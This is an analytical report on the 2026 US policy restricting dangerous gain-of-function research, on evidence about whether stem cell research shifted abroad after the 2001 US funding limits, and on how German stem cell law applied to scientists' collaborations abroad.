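The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. They finished it more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, and replaces the 2017 review framework along with a 2024 policy that was meant to succeed it. It sorts life sciences research into four categories:

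| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, anywhere | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an outside body has reviewed it and made a recommendation |
| Research in a country of concern, or outside the US by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

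Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it overcome immunity, vaccines or treatments, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or serious losses to farm trade.

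The new rules on risky biology cover much more than the 2017 framework did. They can apply to a fungus that kills crops, or to a mirror organism, a hypothetical microbe built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that existing organisms could not fight off such a microbe.

The definition of prohibited research is not clear-cut. A footnote allows for research that contributes to medical products and calls for weighing that possible benefit against the possible harm, so officials have to do some of this weighing before they can decide whether the ban applies. They also have to predict what an experiment will do, as NIAID did when it considered the Wuhan experiments in 2016.

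The rule on countries of concern avoids that problem because it depends on where the research is done. If China is on the government's list, an American agency can't fund any life sciences research in Wuhan, even harmless work, whether or not anyone considers it gain-of-function. Under this rule, NIAID would have had no scientific question to ask EcoHealth. Chinese laboratories won't qualify for linked grants, so those grants won't give NIH access to their records.

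In other foreign countries, the policy relies on the funding agencies' judgement. The head of each agency must ensure that a foreign institution meets American safety standards, consulting the State Department where appropriate. Agencies can choose how to do this, provided their method is based on risk.

### Who judges the experiment

Like NIAID's inquiry to EcoHealth in 2016, the new procedure begins with the applicant. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal meets either gain-of-function definition and attests to the decision in writing. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application. For potentially dangerous research, a committee of at least five people at the institution then helps the scientist assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them.

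The funding agency must look for cases that applicants missed. It sends the potential cases it is considering to a single government-wide panel, the independent third-party review body. The panel should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days for emergencies and cases critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision.

The HHS panel under the 2017 framework depended on referrals from agencies. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that that panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unmodified. The new panel can look for missed cases itself. Each year it may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists denied that their work was potentially dangerous.

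This is a real check on a grantee's word, but the policy sets 25% as a maximum and sets no minimum. Even at the maximum, a wrong attestation would have only a one-in-four chance of being audited. At that rate, an organisation with three wrong attestations would have a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of the panel examining at least one, and the auditors would still have to spot the mistake.

The panel is also less independent than its name implies. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it can only make recommendations. The policy does require it to publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. According to Reason, putting review outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress. GAO noted in January 2026 that members of both chambers had introduced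 bills for an independent board in March 2025.

### Reporting and penalties

A scientist whose experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop it at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline replaces the undefined "immediately" in EcoHealth's award. The policy also restores the duty to stop, which NIAID had dropped from that award.

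The new rules do not settle when the duty begins. EcoHealth's growth benchmark was badly drafted but numerical. The new trigger is that the work "may meet" the definition, and a scientist and a reviewer could easily disagree about that. A foreign laboratory that misread its data would also miss the 24-hour deadline without knowing it.

The policy increases the penalty for failing to recognise and report an unexpected result. An agency can withdraw current funding and exclude the scientist or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. HHS needed years to build its case for a similar exclusion of EcoHealth. Agencies must also make compliance a condition that is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by making false statements. An institution that knowingly signs a false attestation therefore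 risks being sued as well as losing its grants.

Penalties for failing to recognise a danger may make scientists more cautious, but they may also lead them to avoid any experiment a reviewer could later question. The penalties have little effect on a foreign partner that does not expect another American grant.

### Work that federal money does not pay for

The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research is a condition of federal funding. A university that receives federal life sciences money may still do such work with a foundation's money, but it must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder once a year. The policy also "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for stopping it. The annual reports give the government more information than it used to get, though the public may see little of it. The 2025 order called for a public source of information about risky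 research, including privately funded work as far as the law permits, but the policy lets agencies treat institutions' reports on such work as confidential business information.

An institution without federal funding has no duty to report. The government only encourages it to adopt similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so could count against it if it later applies for federal money. The policy's first footnote says that stopping all such research by American entities would take "additional statutory action". The order called for a strategy on privately funded research by November 2025, with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. In July 2026 the policy still described this as something for a working group to explore.

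NIH's rules on foreign partners cover some work that NIH doesn't fund. The agency defines a foreign component as any significant scientific part of a project done outside the United States, "whether or not grant funds are expended". Grantees must disclose such work throughout a project (Neely 2026, *NIH Reminds Researchers of Foreign Component Disclosure Requirements*). American scientists can therefore no longer assume that they may leave out a partner's contribution to an NIH project because the partner paid for it. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for its researchers, NIH considers that most papers with a foreign co-author involve a foreign component. The disclosure rule does not apply to collaborations separate from any NIH project.

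One clause in the 2025 order could cover those separate collaborations. It requires agencies to make every recipient of a life sciences award certify that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" risky research in foreign countries that fails to comply with the order. A university could break this promise by supplying the design for an experiment, even if a foreign government paid for the experiment. But the 2026 policy's list of required award terms includes the order's other three terms and omits this one. The order is still in force, so agencies can add the clause, and much of the policy's effect on foreign collaborations depends on whether they do.

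Most purely computational research is also outside the ban. If a scientist uses software to design a new biological agent, the policy applies only when the proposal includes plans to make it. However, the policy prohibits computational work that involves an entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to watch developments where biology and AI meet, but will not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Under these rules, an American team could design an agent on a computer and leave the laboratory work to a foreign partner with its own money, provided neither the partner nor its country is on the list of concern. The funding ban would not cover that arrangement, though the certification clause might.

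The same limit applies to synthetic DNA screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. By July 13, 2027, institutions with federal funding must buy only from suppliers that follow the new screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, argues that Congress would have to extend the requirement to other buyers.

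### Missed deadlines and paused projects

Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to establish the review body, and until November 17 to publish the list of countries and entities of concern and issue guidance to institutions. There is no clear sign that they did any of these things on time. Harvard Medical School's list, updated to November 16, still includes the policy among future changes and advises institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. Its entry on the policy does not mention a review body, which was due four weeks earlier. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees.

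A delay prolongs the pause on research that NIH has already stopped, because under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until the guidance and the review body both exist. In June 2025, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) set out how the agency would carry out the order. The resulting pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

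Some critics of the policy had wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, thought officials could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated experiments could leave the US less prepared for an outbreak.

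The US government considers some experiments not worth their risks wherever they take place. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could "significantly endanger American lives". The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and does not forbid international collaboration. It classifies experiments as potential dangerous research only if specialists would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

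That wording addresses part of the complaint about vagueness, but Lipsitch's objection is about how officials will apply it. The tuberculosis projects that NIH paused under the 2025 order, before the likelihood standard existed, will be an early test. Once the agencies have set up the new panel, it may decide that many of these projects never belonged in the category.

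## Did stem cell research move abroad after the 2001 US funding limits?

Probably not much stem cell research moved abroad, though nobody has measured this cleanly. After President George W. Bush limited federal funding in August 2001, American research that built on the field's first discoveries fell behind for about three years and then largely recovered. Private and state money inside the United States paid for much of the recovery. American scientists also worked with partners in countries that allowed more, especially to derive new cell lines from embryos, but there are few papers from these collaborations, and the pattern began before the limits.

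### What the rule changed

The Dickey-Wicker amendment already barred federal grants from paying for the destruction of embryos, and so for the derivation of stem cell lines. It was less clear whether a grant could pay for research on lines that someone else had derived, but the health department's chief lawyer decided in 1999 that it could. In August 2000 NIH published guidelines and invited proposals, as Furman, Murray and Stern recount in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). The Bush administration put the proposals on hold while it reviewed the policy.

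On August 9, 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines whose derivation had begun before 9 p.m. Eastern time that day (NIH, 2001). The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented without payment. The White House counted more than 60 such lines, in laboratories in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Sweden.

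The policy was more generous than what came before it, since the Clinton administration had never awarded a grant for this research, but it was also stricter because it excluded every line derived after the deadline, in any country, from federal funding. American scientists could still derive and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had a federal grant for work on the approved lines had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories.

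*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count of 78 approved stem cell lines, of which 21 were usable and four were widely used. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, making them poor candidates for treatments. The shortage may have mattered less for laboratory work. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) notes that scientists everywhere favoured the same few lines, whatever their country's policy, because researchers tend to choose cells that others have already studied.

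President Barack Obama revoked the policy on March 9, 2009, in *Executive Order 13505* (2009). He could not revoke Dickey-Wicker, so federal grants could then pay for research on newer lines but still cannot pay for deriving them. The list of eligible lines closed again in January 2026, when NIH (2026) stopped approving new ones while it considers whether other kinds of cell could replace embryonic stem cells. Scientists may keep using the 503 lines already approved. The ISSCR, the international society of stem cell researchers, has asked NIH to lift the pause.

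### Comparing stem cells with another new field

American stem cell research could have lost ground after 2001 even without Bush's funding limits, since science was growing quickly in Asia and Europe. To separate the effect of the limits from that growth, Furman and colleagues compared stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and both were fashionable. But RNA interference raised no political objections, and its methods were different enough that laboratories rarely worked in both fields or switched between them.

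They started with the 16 human embryonic stem cell papers they could trace from a list of core research in a June 2001 NIH report. For the control field, they used 51 core papers on RNA interference. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the papers that cited each core paper and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Papers usually build on the core papers they cite, so citations roughly measure follow-on research.

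Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year American teams write 40 papers citing the stem cell core and foreign teams write 100, while for RNA interference, the control field, the figures are 80 and 100. The ratio of American to foreign papers is 0.4 in stem cells and 0.8 in the control field. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, so American stem cell output is half the level implied by the control field. If this figure was 1 before the rule and 0.5 afterwards, the researchers attribute the fall to the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

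The statistical model does the same thing while allowing for the fact that some papers are more popular than others and that citations rise and then fall as a paper ages. In simplified form:

expected citations = exp(paper + year + age + *a* × stem cell × after + *b* × stem cell × after × US)

The first three terms adjust for the particular core paper, the calendar year and the paper's age. The term *a* measures how foreign citations of stem cell papers changed compared with those of RNA interference papers, and *b* measures the extra change in American citations. In the example, exp(*b*) corresponds to the 0.5.

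Over 2002 to 2007, American follow-on research was 41% below the level that the control field predicted. In their summary, Furman and colleagues put the lag at 35 to 40%. The average hides a slump and a recovery:

| Year | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output relative to the control field (1 = as predicted) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

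By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error ranged from a shortfall of nearly half to a surplus of a fifth.

The 41% estimate assumes that the two fields had the same split between American and foreign papers before 2001. The yearly figures average 0.79 for 1998 to 2000, which suggests that American scientists already had a somewhat smaller share of stem cell papers, though these early estimates are imprecise. Measured from that starting point, American output was down by about half in 2003 and by closer to a quarter on average over 2002 to 2007, and by 2007 it had returned to its 1998 to 2000 level.

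The slump also started too early for the rule to explain all of it. A project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a decision in August could have affected only a few papers published in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists didn't know whether Bush would fund the research. They accept that this uncertainty, rather than the eventual policy, may have caused much of the slump.

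### Counting papers instead of citations

Other researchers counted stem cell papers and found little or no loss. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010. They credited each paper to every country where an author worked, and compared the results with two fields that the funding limits did not cover: other stem cell research, using adult or animal cells, and RNA interference. The American share was 34% for human embryonic stem cells, 31% for other stem cells and 34% for RNA interference. The 31% covers papers back to 1980. For 1999 to 2010 it was 29%, which makes the American share of embryonic stem cell papers look slightly better by comparison.

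Löser and colleagues counted only original experiments that used the cells, not reviews, commentary or papers on ethics. American teams led 41.2% of these experiments in 2002–06 and 41.6% in 2007–11. Moon and Cho used a keyword search and found that the American share of stem cell papers rose after 2001, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell.

| Study | What the researchers counted | US result |
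|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing 16 core stem cell papers, compared with papers citing 51 on RNA interference, 1996–2007 | 59% below the control field in 2002–03, 29% below in 2004–07 |
| Löser and colleagues | Original experiments with human embryonic stem cells, 2002–11 | Steady at 41–42% of the world total |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, compared with two control fields, 1999–2010 | 34%, against 29% and 34% |
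| Moon and Cho | 993 papers, compared with RNA interference, 1998–2008 | Rose from 22% to 31%, while RNA interference fell from 47% to 34% |

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. A review article or a study of mouse embryos, for example, can cite a famous stem cell discovery without using the cells. Moon and Cho note that the United States seems to decline among papers that cite the 1998 breakthrough, but seems to hold its place among papers that derive or use the cells. The shares in the table are also not all calculated the same way. American authors appear on 423 of Moon and Cho's 993 papers, or 43%, which is close to Löser's figure. Moon and Cho's lower percentages evidently come from dividing by the total number of country credits, which is larger than the number of papers.

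Timing explains more, because a slump in the first five years after the 1998 discovery would barely change the American share for the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues count only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells from those years, about 2% of the total to 2010. Löser and colleagues give yearly figures, and in 2003, the worst year in the citation data, the American share was 45%. But that is 14 of 31 papers, so three more or fewer would move the share by about ten points.

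The choice of control field matters most for the later years. Löser and colleagues object to RNA interference because any competent molecular biology laboratory could adopt it, while embryonic stem cells were scarce, hard to keep alive and required special training. The two fields might therefore have spread around the world at different speeds even without the US rule. Furman and colleagues tried two other controls. Compared with neighbouring articles in the same journals, American output fell 46% short in 2002–03 and 22% short in 2004–07. Compared with other stem cell research, it fell 36% short in 2002–03 and showed no shortfall in 2004–07. They trust the comparison with other stem cell research least, because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to adult or animal ones, so the rule probably affected that field too.

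The slump of 2002 and 2003 appears in comparisons with all three control groups, so it was probably real, at least in research that built on the first discoveries. The evidence for a lasting loss is much weaker, because it depends on the choice of control field and the loss does not appear in the counts of experiments.

### Deriving new lines

Totals for the whole field can hide an effect on the work the rule discouraged most, which was deriving new stem cell lines. Much of the other research, such as turning stem cells into nerve or heart cells, could continue with federal money and approved lines. Federal grants had not paid for derivation before 2001 either, but the rule made new lines less useful because scientists could not study them on federal grants.

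Moon and Cho sorted their papers into derivation, differentiation (turning stem cells into other types of cell) and medical applications. The American share of derivation papers was 25% in 1998–2001, 13.9% in 2002–05 and 27.3% in 2006–08. The American share of differentiation papers rose throughout. In 2002–05 China's and the UK's shares of derivation papers each rose by 16.7 percentage points, and South Korea's rose by 8.3. During those years a South Korean scientist, Hwang Woo-suk, alarmed American researchers with a claim, later found to be fraudulent, that he had derived stem cell lines matched to individual patients.

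The apparent displacement rests on very few papers. The US share fell from 25% to 13.9% while the number of American papers rose from two to five, and China's gain of 16.7 points amounts to about six papers. A better test compares the five American papers of 2002–05 with the roughly eleven expected if the US share of derivation papers had matched its share of the whole field. Moon and Cho calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Americans probably did derive fewer lines than expected for a few years, but it is unclear whether foreign scientists derived more as a result, since China and South Korea were expanding their research anyway.

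### Replacement money at home

Some American laboratories replaced federal money much more easily than others. Furman and colleagues estimate that the shortfall was about 33% at the 25 leading American research universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only partly. Scientists they interviewed said the rule mattered most at institutions that depended on federal grants.

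Rich universities such as Harvard could raise private money. Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Several of its scientists kept a separate laboratory for embryonic stem cells. Cornell and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre also received pledges of more than $10 million each. Nobody has an exact total, but Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the rule. Raising the money and building the laboratories took time, which fits a recovery that began in 2004.

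State money came after the recovery had started. New Jersey paid out the first state research grants in December 2005. By 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, the states were providing $250 million for the research. NIH spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 financial year, so the states had become the larger public funder, although scientists had received only part of the state money as grants by then.

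Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding stem cell research in 2005–06 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey) with Maryland and New York, which began in 2007–08, and with the states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. Then they rose sharply in the early states, fell in the states without funding, and recovered in Maryland and New York once money arrived. California came to account for 30% of American papers. Most of the states that funded the research were already strong in biology, so the money may not explain the whole difference, but the timing suggests it explains some of it.

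When private donations replace federal grants, the research stays in the United States rather than leaking abroad. The number of American papers barely changes, so a researcher who looked only at national totals might conclude that the rule had no effect.

### Foreign partners

The other way around the rule was to work with foreign scientists, who could derive a stem cell line with local money. Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors fell the most after the rule. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell significantly in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards. This is good evidence that collaboration protected some research from the rule, but steady joint work does not show that research moved abroad.

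Vakili and colleagues classed 34 countries as flexible on embryonic stem cell research and ten as constrained. From 2002 to 2010, American stem cell scientists wrote papers with partners in flexible countries at 3.9 times the rate they did with partners in constrained countries. The ratio was 1.5 in other stem cell research and in RNA interference research. Vakili and colleagues suggest that collaboration may have been a hedge against the restrictions at home.

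A simpler explanation is that constrained countries did little of this research, so Americans had few potential partners there. Flexible countries produced 54% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells and constrained countries 11%, a ratio of 4.9 to one. In the control fields the ratio was about 1.5 to one, the same as the partnering rate. Americans therefore worked with scientists in flexible countries about as often as expected from the number of papers those countries produced, or slightly less. The 3.9 figure reflects the laws of Germany, Japan and other constrained countries at least as much as the American rule.

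The evidence on derivation has a similar weakness. Moon and Cho report that 26 of 37 American derivation papers (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% of differentiation papers and 23% of RNA interference papers. But both derivation papers from 1998–2001, before the rule could have had much effect, also had one. James Thomson, who derived the first lines in Wisconsin, had long worked with an Israeli scientist.

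Moon and Cho also scored each country's policy from 1 (permissive) to 4 (prohibitive), with the United States at 2, and averaged the scores of the countries on each American paper. Derivation papers averaged 1.80 and RNA interference papers 1.93, which they interpret as a sign that derivation researchers sought out permissive countries. But a paper with only American authors scores exactly 2, and far more of the RNA interference papers had only American authors. Among papers with a foreign author, the average works out to about 1.7 in both fields. Derivation researchers collaborated abroad more often, but not with more permissive countries.

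The best evidence that the rule itself caused growth abroad comes from a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, cited by Vakili and colleagues. McMahon interviewed people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several in each country told her that the field was a strategic choice partly because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells. This kind of leakage can happen without any American scientist moving or sending anything abroad, because a foreign government sees an opening and spends its own money. The interviews don't show how much these governments spent for that reason.

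### Why there is no leakage rate

A leakage rate requires separate figures for the foreign rise and the American fall. The main estimate by Furman and colleagues combines them, because it compares American output with foreign output. Suppose each would have been 100 papers without the rule. Both of these outcomes produce a ratio of 0.6, close to their average for 2002–07:

| | US papers | Foreign papers | Ratio | Leakage rate |
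|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Research moves abroad | 75 | 125 | 0.6 | 100% |

The term *a* in their model comes closer to measuring leakage because it tracks foreign papers alone. It implies that foreign stem cell output was 7% above the level predicted from RNA interference research in 2002–03 and 28% above it in 2004–07. Neither difference is statistically significant. For 2002–03, the margin of error runs from about 40% below the predicted level to double that level, so the result is consistent with no leakage or a great deal.

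Better statistics would not solve the other problems. Most stem cell papers reported work that the rule allowed, such as studies of approved lines, and none of these teams separated those papers from papers on lines that federal money could not fund. An author's address doesn't show where the experiment was done or who paid for it, so a joint American and Israeli paper could describe research that had moved abroad or research that would have been done in Israel anyway.

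The size of the American decline also depends on the policy the rule is compared with. If the Clinton guidelines had survived, scientists could have used federal money to study new stem cell lines, which the rule prohibited. But NIH had made no grants for the research before 2001, so the rule increased federal funding compared with that period.

The repeal in 2009 is another, weaker test. If much American research had moved abroad to escape the rule, some should have returned once Obama lifted the rule. In the count by Löser and colleagues, the American share was 40.7% in 2011, about the same as during the restrictions. Two years is a short time, though, and by then many laboratories had turned to induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells.

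### Countries with outright limits

Legal limits on the research itself had a larger and longer-lasting association with national output than the US funding limits did. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, which include Germany, Italy, France and Japan, produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference over the same years. Their scientists were clearly capable of the work, but published less than half as much of it as their share of the other two fields would predict. *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores*, a comparison based on the PubMed database, shows a similar pattern, with Italy and Germany scoring very low on human embryonic stem cell research and South Korea and Australia scoring highest.

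The classification is debatable. Moon and Cho put Japan among the permissive countries, but it had one of the largest gaps, with 4% of embryonic stem cell papers against 9% or 10% in the control fields. Without Japan, the constrained countries still had 7% of embryonic stem cell papers, against 19% and 15% in the control fields. It is harder to rule out that public unease in these countries discouraged scientists and funders as well as producing the laws.

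These shares can't be used to tell where the missing research went. If 100 papers were divided as other stem cell research was, 28 would come from constrained countries, 43 from flexible ones and 29 from the United States. If limits eliminated 19 of the constrained countries' papers and nobody replaced them, the shares would become 11%, 53% and 36%. The shares would be the same if 17 papers instead moved to the flexible countries and the United States in proportion to their existing output. The actual shares were 11%, 54% and 34%, which fit a leakage rate of either zero or 100%.

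German scientists still took part in some of the research that Germany restricted. Moon and Cho report that Germany contributed about as much to derivation papers as Sweden, which had a permissive policy, because German scientists worked on them with partners abroad.

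## Can a national law follow its researchers across the border?

A national law can follow researchers abroad, but it is hard to enforce and can deter them from legal work. Germany punishes people who help, from German soil, to destroy an embryo in a country that allows it. From 2002 to 2008, lawyers disagreed about whether a scientist in Germany committed a crime by working with a foreign team that used newer stem cell lines. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone for such work, but some scientists and their foreign partners still avoided joint projects. In 2008 the German parliament limited the disputed rule to cells inside Germany. The European Union relies on conditions attached to its research grants, which are clearer but apply only to projects in its own programme.

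### The German embryo laws

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since January 1991, forbids creating a human embryo except to start a pregnancy. It also forbids using an embryo for any purpose that does not serve its preservation (DRZE, *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*). Creating an embryo for another purpose is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine (*The Embryo Protection Act*, 1990, Bundestag translation). Deriving an embryonic stem cell line destroys the embryo, so it is illegal in Germany.

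The Act had no rule on importing cells that someone else had derived. This began to matter in 2000, when the German researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, to fund a project using imported cells. Taupitz recalls in *The German Stem Cell Act* that some people took the gap as permission and others as an oversight. Politicians asked the DFG to postpone its decision until parliament had decided.

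The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) took effect on July 1 of that year. It bans the import and use of embryonic stem cells but lets the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, approve exceptions for research. One of its stated aims is to keep German demand from causing the destruction of embryos. The legislators were trying to prevent leakage, because Germany's ban on deriving the cells would protect few embryos if German laboratories could order new lines from abroad.

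Germany's Stem Cell Act let scientists import only embryonic stem cell lines derived before January 1, 2002, so their orders could not lead anyone to destroy an embryo. President Bush's August 2001 deadline worked in the same way, but it restricted only federally funded research, while the German date applied regardless of who paid.

The cells also had to be legally derived in their country of origin and meet further conditions under German law. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors could not have been paid. The law also excluded lines from embryos that clinics had rejected because of a genetic defect, although these lines are especially useful for studying inherited diseases.

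### Was a joint project a crime?

Germany's Stem Cell Act set a penalty of up to three years in prison for using embryonic stem cells without approval, but it did not specify whether this applied only to use in Germany. The omission was serious because of two general rules of German criminal law. Under section 9 of the Criminal Code, translated in UNODC's *Place of the offence* (1998), German law applies to a person who helps from German territory with an offence abroad, even if the act is legal where it happens. Section 5 extends German law to some offences that public officials commit abroad in connection with their work. These officials include university scientists and many employees of the Max Planck Society, a large network of research institutes.

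Lawyers held three views of how these rules combined, according to the Ethikrat's *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes*, a July 2007 opinion from the National Ethics Council, which advised the government. For a foreign laboratory that legally used lines derived after the cut-off date, the three views had these consequences:

| What the scientist does | Broad view | Prevailing view | Narrow view |
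|---|---|---|---|
| A company scientist in Germany advises the laboratory | Crime | No crime | No crime |
| A company scientist in Germany runs a joint project with the laboratory | Crime | Crime | No crime |
| A university professor uses the cells there on an official visit | Crime | Crime | No crime |

The broad and narrow views both started from the fact that a German agency can approve work only in Germany. On the broad view, all use abroad was therefore unapproved, and any contribution to it from Germany was a crime. On the narrow view, the Act did not cover work abroad.

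Most criminal lawyers seem to have agreed that the Act applied only within Germany, so someone who merely helped a foreign laboratory was not assisting in a crime. But German criminal law treats partners in a joint act as if each had done what the others did, so a scientist who ran a project together with a foreign laboratory counted as having used the cells too. It is hard to tell helpers from partners in an ordinary collaboration, and the Ethikrat thought that even exchanging know-how, raising money or sitting on a project's committee carried some legal risk. On a broad reading, foreign colleagues who never left their own country could also be liable.

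Some opponents of reform denied that there was a problem, including the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, which argued that the penalty already applied only inside Germany. That was a reasonable legal opinion, but no court had confirmed it. The Ethikrat found no case law in July 2007, and no prosecution for work abroad seems to have followed. The lack of cases does not show that the rule was harmless, because scientists who stayed out of joint projects gave prosecutors nothing to investigate.

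### What scientists did about the risk

DFG's *Stammzellforschung in Deutschland* (2006) reported that foreign scientists were increasingly refusing to work with German institutions or visit them as guests, because they might also be liable. German scientists could not be sure they were allowed to advise international expert groups dealing with newer stem cell lines. According to Taupitz, DFG also knew of researchers who had avoided the field or left it. These reports are useful, but DFG was campaigning to change the law and did not count the lost collaborations.

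The publication figures are at most weak evidence that legal limits held back research. By the end of 2005, scientists in Germany had published three of the world's 315 papers on human embryonic stem cells, less than 1%, compared with nearly 5% of papers on animal and adult stem cells. Other countries with legal limits also published less than expected. The Ethikrat warned against blaming the cut-off date for Germany's low share, because German laboratories had no human embryonic stem cells before 2002 and most research elsewhere relied on lines that were also open to Germans. It was more worried that nobody had applied for a new permit in 2007.

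The cut-off date was becoming a bigger obstacle as the old lines aged. They were largely the same few contaminated lines that American scientists could study on federal grants. Meanwhile the EU was about to spend more than €50 million, some of it from German taxpayers, on projects that could use any line.

In 2006 the commission that reviews German stem cell projects reported that scientists in Germany were developing methods on the old lines, and that their partners in EU projects were then applying those methods abroad to better lines that could not be brought into Germany. The rule did not stop the collaboration, but it meant that the more useful half of the work was done in other countries.

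### The 2008 amendment

The DFG wanted parliament to abolish the cut-off date, drop the criminal penalty, limit the Act to Germany and allow medical uses of the cells. Fourteen members of the National Ethics Council proposed replacing the date with a check on each import, in which the applicant would have to show that nobody in Germany had prompted the derivation. They also wanted to restrict imports to lines from non-profit cell banks and to treat violations as regulatory offences. Nine members opposed any change to the date, partly because it would be hard to find out who had prompted a derivation abroad. One member favoured a later date.

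On April 11, 2008, parliament voted 346 to 228 for the later date, which let scientists import stem cell lines derived before May 1, 2007. The new cutoff fell a few days before a parliamentary hearing opened the debate, so no laboratory could have made new lines in response to it. The bill's sponsors described the change as a one-time measure (Bundestag, 2008). Both of the larger groups on the council had predicted that any new date would soon have to be moved again, but the official text of the law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), still had the 2007 date after its 2017 revision.

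Parliament also settled the question of joint projects by limiting the Act to imports and the use of cells located in Germany. The maximum penalty remained three years. Even legislators who wanted to keep the old cut-off date had proposed this limit. Their bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2008), called it inappropriate to threaten public officials with punishment for joining research abroad.

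Interest in the field recovered. A government report to the Bundestag recorded 20 new permits in the reporting period ending in December 2011, and 16 of the 18 recipients had never held one before. The amendment brought better cells and legal certainty at the same time, so it is unclear from the permits which mattered more.

The Embryo Protection Act did not change, and it still applies to some conduct abroad. Anyone in Germany who helps a foreign laboratory derive a new stem cell line commits a crime, however small the contribution, and state-employed scientists can be liable even for work done entirely abroad. Moon and Cho's count of derivation papers includes some with German co-authors, who either kept to later steps, such as testing the finished cells, or were not deterred by the threat of prosecution.

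### Conditions on European money

EU countries have never agreed on what scientists may do with embryos, so the EU sets its limits through grants. The regulation behind Horizon Europe, its 2021–27 research programme, rules out funding for cloning to produce a child, changes to human DNA that descendants could inherit, and the creation of embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells (EUR-Lex, 2025).

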